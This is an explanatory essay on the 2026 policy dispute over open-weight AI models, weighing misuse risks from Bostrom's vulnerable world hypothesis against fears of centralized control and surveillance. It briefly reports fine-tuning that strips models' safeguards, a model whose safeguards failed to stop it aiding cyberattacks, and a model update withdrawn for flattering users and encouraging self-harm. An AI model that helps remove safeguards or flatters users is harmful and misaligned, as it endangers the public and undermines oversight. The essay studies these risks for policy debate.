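# Decentralized AI or Central Oversight: Open-Weight Models, Tyranny and Catastrophe

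## Open-weight models and the dispute over releasing them

The dispute over decentralized AI is about who should hold the most capable models. Some people want those models spread widely, so that no government, company or faction can use AI to rule everyone else. Others expect that if many people hold a dangerous capability, somebody will use it, and they see surveillance or central control as the only protection. Much of the argument is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

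A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a guess at the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, usually called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over an enormous amount of text, until the guesses are good. The weights then contain what the model has learned. The developer can store them as ordinary files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

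Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the working memory of a home computer, so only people who can buy or rent a cluster of specialised chips can run it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

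A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts closed models at one end of a spectrum. At the other end are fully open-source models, whose developers release the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Open-weight models fall in between, though people often blur the labels. For example, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) is about Kimi K3, which most Western coverage calls open-weight.

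### What a developer gives up on release

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block particular users, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all four powers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

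In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that it says was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single site. OpenAI could stop offering that model's files, which would make them harder to find, but it could not replace or delete the copies already on other people's machines, or stop their owners from passing them on.

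People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave them off. Others are behaviors trained into the weights, such as declining harmful requests, and further training on new examples (fine-tuning) can overwrite them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at most make removal onerous. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable in some studies, but it failed in one attempt on gpt-oss.

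Closed models have weaknesses too. Users trick them into giving harmful answers through cleverly worded requests, and thieves could steal their weights. But a closed model's developer who discovers such a trick can respond to it for every user at once, which an open-weight model's developer can't do.

Anyone who can give the developer orders can also have a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it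 as offering borderless access. The department later reversed its decision, according to Lawfare. People who worry about misuse will see the episode as evidence that a model can be shut off in an emergency, while those who worry about power will object that one government department cut off customers all over the world.

### The open-weight lag

How much this matters depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones. During the lag, defenders can use the new capability, for instance to find and fix security holes in their own software, while the developer still controls who else gets it.

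Estimates of how far open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones range from four months to a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates the lag at under a year. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate of 6 to 12 months, and AISI earlier estimated 4 to 8 months using outside data.

In July 2026 AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills more carefully. It paired the leading open-weight models with closed models that did about equally well on the same tests, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven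 months, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The open models were also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the comparable closed model cost $12.50.

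That trend may not continue steadily. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. The first newer evidence comes from a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat every earlier open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

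On general benchmarks, the same model looked much closer to the frontier. AKE's *China* (2026), a risk briefing, reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite scores, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The lag therefore seems to be short for everyday work and longer for at least one of the skills people fear most, and both are estimated in months.

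### July 2026

China's government had doubts about openness before the month's main events. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from about 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). The options reportedly went as far as barring public release.

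On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup in which Alibaba has invested, launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights at the end of the month. Within a day K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to rank first there, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source."

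Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* dates these reports to about 20 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described the idea as a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. That is much narrower than a ban on anyone publishing weights, but participants in the later debate often conflated the two.

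The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Accounts of who signed it differ, mainly because the list kept growing, but Anthropic is not on any version. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Palantir but not OpenAI. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 27 July the letter had 77 signatories. A copy from August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), still carries the July date but lists about 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

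The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on a single provider. They concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also cite the history of open-source software, where many people inspecting the code found many bugs.

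The comparison with open-source software is limited. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it to stay safe, but a person who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix. The signatories' argument about research is stronger, because outsiders can study an open-weight model in ways that a closed service does not allow, and AISI says that some of its own safety work requires access to weights.

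Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, but he wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless, since the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses.

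His main worry was instead that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression at home. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models' weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. To prevent this, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. His second worry was the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models from any country could pose a greater risk of such misuse than closed ones, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

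Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say it does. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might work quickly with widely available materials while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Neither side offered measurements, and both had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side, because OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models and still signed.

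### What governments have done since

China has moved further than the United States, toward restrictions that few would have expected from Xi's speech. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers may release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Among other things, the list would prohibit exporting core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

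AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but exempt access through websites, apps and other online services. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted model on its Chinese developer's computers without receiving the weights, but putting a copy on the customer's own machines might require permission. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft also exempts anything already in the public domain, which is sensible because no export rule could bring it back. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

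Outside observers read the draft more as a warning than as a closure. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), wrote that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models, but was not doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, treats the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. It also examines what that means for AI sovereignty, the goal of countries that want AI no foreign power can take away. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models in September were Chinese. A change of policy in Beijing would therefore affect many users in other countries.

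The July proposal in Washington had not become a ban by late September, when Hedlin was still arguing against a ban and describing it as a temptation. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy was promoting American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Cheung and Wang note that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

Two fears underlie the trade policy. One is that a few people will control AI, and through it everybody else. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares the choice to one between free yeomen and corporate serfs, on the ground that only an open-weight model can truly be its user's property. The other fear is that many people will hold a dangerous capability, including some whom any sensible gatekeeper would have refused. Both fears come from the fact that no government can switch off a released copy of a model,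 whether its user is a dissident or a terrorist.

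## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The worry that somebody will misuse a widely held capability is older than AI. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Japan. The version people now argue about comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote about technology in general and mentioned the dangers of AI only in passing, so applying the paper to open-weight models takes some work.

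### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Nobody can put a ball back, because technologies can't be un-invented. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

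His main example is an altered history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the ingredients would not have worked either, since glass and metal are everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, attackers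 destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

### The formal statement

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition."

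That condition is today's world order, which he says has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when they think their vital security is at stake. Finally, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

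Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting more than a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

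A worldwide dictatorship that kept its subjects alive and its economy running would not meet this threshold, however long it lasted. Bostrom mentions a variant of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which would include the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, but he mostly uses the lower threshold. Someone who accepts the usual hypothesis therefore has to weigh the danger of lasting tyranny separately.

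### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses easy nukes as his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike." During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a single strike. If some technology had made them easy to track, whichever side struck first might have survived relatively unscathed. Both sides would have known this, and the fear of being struck first could by itself have started a war between governments with ordinary motives.

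Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when many people each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. He thinks it plausible that half the world would take an action that saved them less than 1 per cent of their income, even if the combined effect was devastation.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that carries a hidden risk of catastrophic accident. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases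 where well-coordinated people would have gone ahead anyway. If rivalry pushes people to accept a known risk, he classes the case as Type-2a.

### How easy is too easy

Whether a technology counts as Type-1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive this, although well-resourced groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom," a similar team can spend a year making a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. One team succeeding anywhere would be enough to cause this, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

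At the other extreme, a bomb that destroys only one city can still be a black ball if almost anyone can make it. Hundreds of attackers would each destroy a city without needing to coordinate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that no punishment could deter some group larger than one in a million people, or more than 8,000 people today. Their motives might include ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity.

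Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require. The number might be anywhere from one to thousands, and he proposes treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely (a uniform prior in log space).

Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed to cause devastation lies between 1 and 10,000, a range of four orders of magnitude. Reducing the number willing to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the technology requires more than 5,000 attackers. The interval from 5,000 to 10,000 spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 0.30 / 4, or 7.5 per cent. The reduction would be 10 per cent if the range were three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if it were six.

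The result depends heavily on the prior. If analysts knew that a weapon required almost as many attackers as the residual contained, halving the residual would help greatly. Bostrom also allows that changing or screening people could help early on, while only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use the technology. He thinks that period could last several years.

### What Bostrom leaves open

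Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that preventive policing and global governance would protect against most vulnerabilities, and he sketches a High-tech Panopticon in which everyone wears a camera. He presents this protection as one reason in favor of such measures, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he declines to say whether it outweighs the dangers of despotism. Futurism overstated what he wrote when it reported, in coverage of a TED talk about the paper, that he argues mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity.

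The misreading is partly Bostrom's fault. His opening summary states that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance," and a hurried reader could easily take that as a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the EA Forum, led to an argument with readers over this point, in which its author cited the sentence. The readers were right that the sentence is conditional, but as one of them admitted, Bostrom could have been clearer.

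### Could an open-weight model be a Type-1 technology?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights. The contrast is correct but incomplete, because somebody who downloads a capable open-weight model does not yet have a weapon. The model supplies knowledge and a growing share of the labour, but no materials.

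Nuclear weapons are hard to build mainly because the materials are hard to get. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts a conversation in which the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would take little besides plutonium, explosives and some things from a hardware store. Even then, the main obstacle was evidently the control of plutonium rather than ignorance. A model that explained bomb design perfectly would therefore change little unless it also provided an easier way to produce plutonium.

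Biology gives more cause for worry. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), releasing a model with expert-level skill in virology could let rogue actors without expertise engineer catastrophic weapons. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2026. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called biology by far his greatest worry and suggested that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his description of a disturbed loner whom AI raises to the level of a PhD virologist. In Bostrom's terms, the apocalyptic residual stays the same size, but many more of its members become able to act.

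Attackers helped by a model would still have to obtain biological materials and do the laboratory work. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. Governments could do this even after a model's weights were public. Astral Codex Ten points out that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin do not scale to mass killing. That record is less reassuring about future attackers, because a model might give them the expert help that past attackers lacked.

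Cyberattacks, by contrast, need no special materials, and a model can carry out much of the attack itself. But they may not do enough damage to count as devastation, which would mean halving the world economy for more than a decade or killing more than a billion people. Bostrom described the cyberattacks of his time as dramatically less destructive than nuclear weapons. Many thefts and shutdowns could do great harm without coming near his threshold.

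An open-weight model is therefore unlikely to be a black ball by itself, but it could be the last missing part of one. Bostrom's formal statement allows for this because it refers to a set of capabilities. A model, mail-order DNA and cheap laboratory equipment might together make mass killing easy, even though none of them would alone. A model might also discover a new weapon that needs only common ingredients.

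In either case, openness would shorten the period in which only specialists could use the technology. Bostrom hoped that screening laboratory staff during those years would allow time to prepare other defences. That time would be much shorter if a closed model had the specialists' skill and an open-weight model matched it four to seven months later, the lag AISI found for cyber skills.

### When the powerful are the danger

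Several AI dangers fit Type-2a better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to locate nuclear warheads, intercontinental missiles and submarines, a situation close to the first strike Bostrom imagines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that truly effective missile defence would have a similar effect, because a state that had it could attack without fearing retaliation. A government could pursue either capability with models it never released.

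The race to build superintelligence, which Bostrom mentions, is another Type-2a case. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Open weights probably add few competitors to that race because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, people can use a downloaded model without becoming a frontier laboratory.

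Bostrom gives the example most relevant to people who fear tyranny in a footnote. Today a ruler who killed much of the population would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. Bostrom adds that such a ruler might also have less reason to kill, since the police would already keep order and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living. Even so, keeping capable models away from the public would not restrain this ruler and might make resistance harder.

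### Is the world really like this?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in November 2018, in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that people in technology kept warning him that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend. He later added a remark by the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg wrote that weapons had become vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

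This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is already rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because no trend before 1933 would have revealed whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make. Cost is also a poor guide when the attacker does not pay it. One of Hanson's readers made this point about thieves and unguarded Soviet warheads, and it applies even better to open-weight models, because the developer pays for the training and everybody else can copy the result.

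Hanson's more general worry, drawn from the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, is that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that call for more government against those that call for less. Bostrom offers little help with this comparison because he says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government, which he considers well known. Hanson thinks somebody should look for new downsides as energetically as Bostrom looks for new upsides.

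Nielsen calls the opposing view the friendly world hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. One argument for it is that if easy catastrophes were possible, one would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter arise by chance, while people who understand the chemistry or physics can search for the dangerous ones.

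Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. An inhabitant who learned enough chemistry could start a blaze with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. The example is still useful because it describes a vulnerable world whose inhabitants have no reason to suspect the danger, but it is not evidence that Earth is vulnerable. He concedes that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies.

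*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is more optimistic, arguing that faster invention also brings antidotes. A cheap engineered virus might meet a cheaper vaccine. One reader objected that discovering a vaccine is different from deploying it, because an attacker may need to release a virus only once, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. Another replied that a virus which vaccines or masks could stop would not be a Type-1 vulnerability, since Bostrom's definition assumes devastation by default. That is true, but it defines Type-1 by the failure of defences and leaves open whether any real technology meets the definition.

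David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could collapse without any black ball, because useful inventions come to depend on one another and companies prefer efficiency to spare capacity. If a system needs all N of its components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). For a hundred components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, that is 63 per cent. Shared suppliers make matters worse. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory.

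This would end in collapse only if failures spread or shared a cause, and people could not return to simpler systems. Manheim acknowledges that these are assumptions. He regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, but the remedies differ because preventive policing is no use against a collapse that nobody intends. A world that relied on two or three closed models would have the kind of shared weakness he describes, as would one in which everybody had downloaded the same open model.

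The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventors do not draw blindly from the urn, because each technology grows out of others. He argues that researchers could map those connections and find the black balls before anybody reaches them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which parts do what, instead of replacing every part. Bostrom had already conceded some of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their color, or strings that connect them, and he favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Ćirković calls his proposals additions rather than criticisms. A good map would be dangerous to publish, since it would show attackers where to look.

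Ćirković also proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalizes a significant part of it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, surveillance meant to contain the residual could enlarge it. His evidence is thin, since he relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian movements, not on any study of people who have tried to cause mass destruction. But the possibility is still a problem for Bostrom, because by his own arithmetic, police who caught half of all attackers would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A doubling of the residual would cancel that gain.

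## Surveillance and global governance as the remedy

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by elimination. If a technology would let the apocalyptic residual devastate civilization, people could try to stop the technology, change the motives of those who might misuse it, police them before they act, or bring states under a common authority. He thinks neither stopping technology nor changing motives would work in general, and he finds similar gaps in secrecy and deterrence.

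### What Bostrom rules out

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks the permanent stagnation that followed would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favor giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium in a small plant and would have little benefit beyond slightly cheaper nuclear power. But this is possible only if researchers see the danger coming, and it helps little if others carry on.

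Changing people's motives does little against a Type-1 technology if one remaining attacker is enough to cause devastation. It could do more where only a few governments have that power. Two nuclear rivals would have much less reason to strike first if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Secrecy mostly delays the spread of dangerous knowledge, since other people can rediscover what is hidden. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission before the Manhattan Project, but others objected. Much later, scientists tried to withhold some research on avian flu, and the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom adds that very successful secrecy might leave no public trace, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is. Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for materials as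 common as glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

That leaves global governance and preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop them before they carry out a destructive act. This argument by elimination is weaker than it looks, because it rejects other measures only for failing to cover every case. Several partial measures together might be enough for a government facing one known biological danger. Bostrom himself suggests starting with some of these, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of equipment.

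*How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, defines effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation. Policing inside each country would not stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks it might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He also wants a global authority because an attacker could release a pandemic from any country that declined to watch its citizens. He compares a state that refused such surveillance out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

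He says that one superpower strong enough to impose the remedy on everyone else would, in theory, be satisfactory for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation. Many supporters of open weights would see that as the outcome they want to prevent.

### The High-tech Panopticon

In the system Bostrom imagines, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station," where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch police or a drone. People may remove their tags only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them,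 and both software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is hypothetical and isn't based on a system design. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

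Accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, which makes 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. A detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the innocent. It flags

- 8,000 × 0.99 ≈ 7,900 plotters
- 8 billion × 0.001 ≈ 8 million innocent people

A flagged person therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter. Bostrom expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Jailing everyone this detector flagged would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. To reach Bostrom's ratio, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent without missing more plotters.

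Human review would help a great deal if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the software's. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 7,840 plotters and only 8,000 innocent people flagged. But the mistakes would often coincide, since a vaccine researcher handling a dangerous virus might worry the officer for the same reason the software flagged the feed. Review would also take about 167,000 eight-hour shifts a day if the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day and officers spent ten minutes on each feed.

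The first check would also miss 80 plotters. Catching the other 7,920 would prevent most of the destruction if each plotter could destroy one city, but it would achieve very little if one release of a pathogen could kill billions. Bostrom and van der Merwe accept that for a sufficiently destructive and easy technology, even one person evading the network would be unacceptable. For a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the system's chance of missing each plotter could be no higher than about one in 800,000, assuming misses were independent.

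Better engineering would not necessarily solve the problem either. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma," in which a regime looking for rare threats can only choose which kind of error to tolerate. More data does not remove the dilemma, partly because citizens adapt to surveillance and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures. The article is about political threats, which are vaguer than bomb-making, whereas Bostrom's system would look for physical preparations. He acknowledges that much depends on whether these differ visibly from permitted behavior, but in biology they often might not.

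### Does openness invite surveillance?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. A developer can monitor how people use a closed model but not a downloaded one, so a government that wanted to know how people were using a released model would have to watch the hardware or the people.

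Monitoring hardware is feasible as long as the most capable models need a cluster of specialised chips, as Kimi K3 does. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht expects the US government to require infrastructure companies to get permission before hosting models. He also thinks a state could use the most advanced AI to monitor the production and use of chips. But he expects today's most dangerous capabilities to reach consumer hardware eventually, and the government would then have to inspect private computers. Bostrom's Panopticon would make such inspections unnecessary, because the tags would record everything people typed, and encryption would not protect them. Monitoring DNA orders would be less intrusive but would not help against cyberattacks.

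Some people conclude that releasing capable models now will create demand for harsher surveillance later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) makes this case while supporting open source, which it calls an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few technology companies. It argues that if the means of attack spread faster than defences can adapt, people who release everything as quickly as possible could bring about the surveillance state they fear most.

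The essay's precedent is the American response to the attacks of September 2001. Until then, people could drive between Canada and the United States without a passport. After nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people and letters containing anthrax began to arrive a week later, Congress passed the Patriot Act and the government paid for new surveillance technology. According to the essay, this was an overreaction. Fear of Islamic terrorism later subsided, but the security measures stayed, and officials expanded them and turned some against domestic threats. Astral Codex Ten predicts a similar reaction to AI, in which the government would panic and ban everything if an AI-assisted anthrax mailing killed two people.

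The precedent is good evidence that a frightening attack can lead to lasting surveillance. It is weaker evidence about the effects of openness, because the hijackers did not rely on anyone publishing a dangerous new technology. Open weights would increase the demand for surveillance only to the extent that they caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened, or made other attacks worse.

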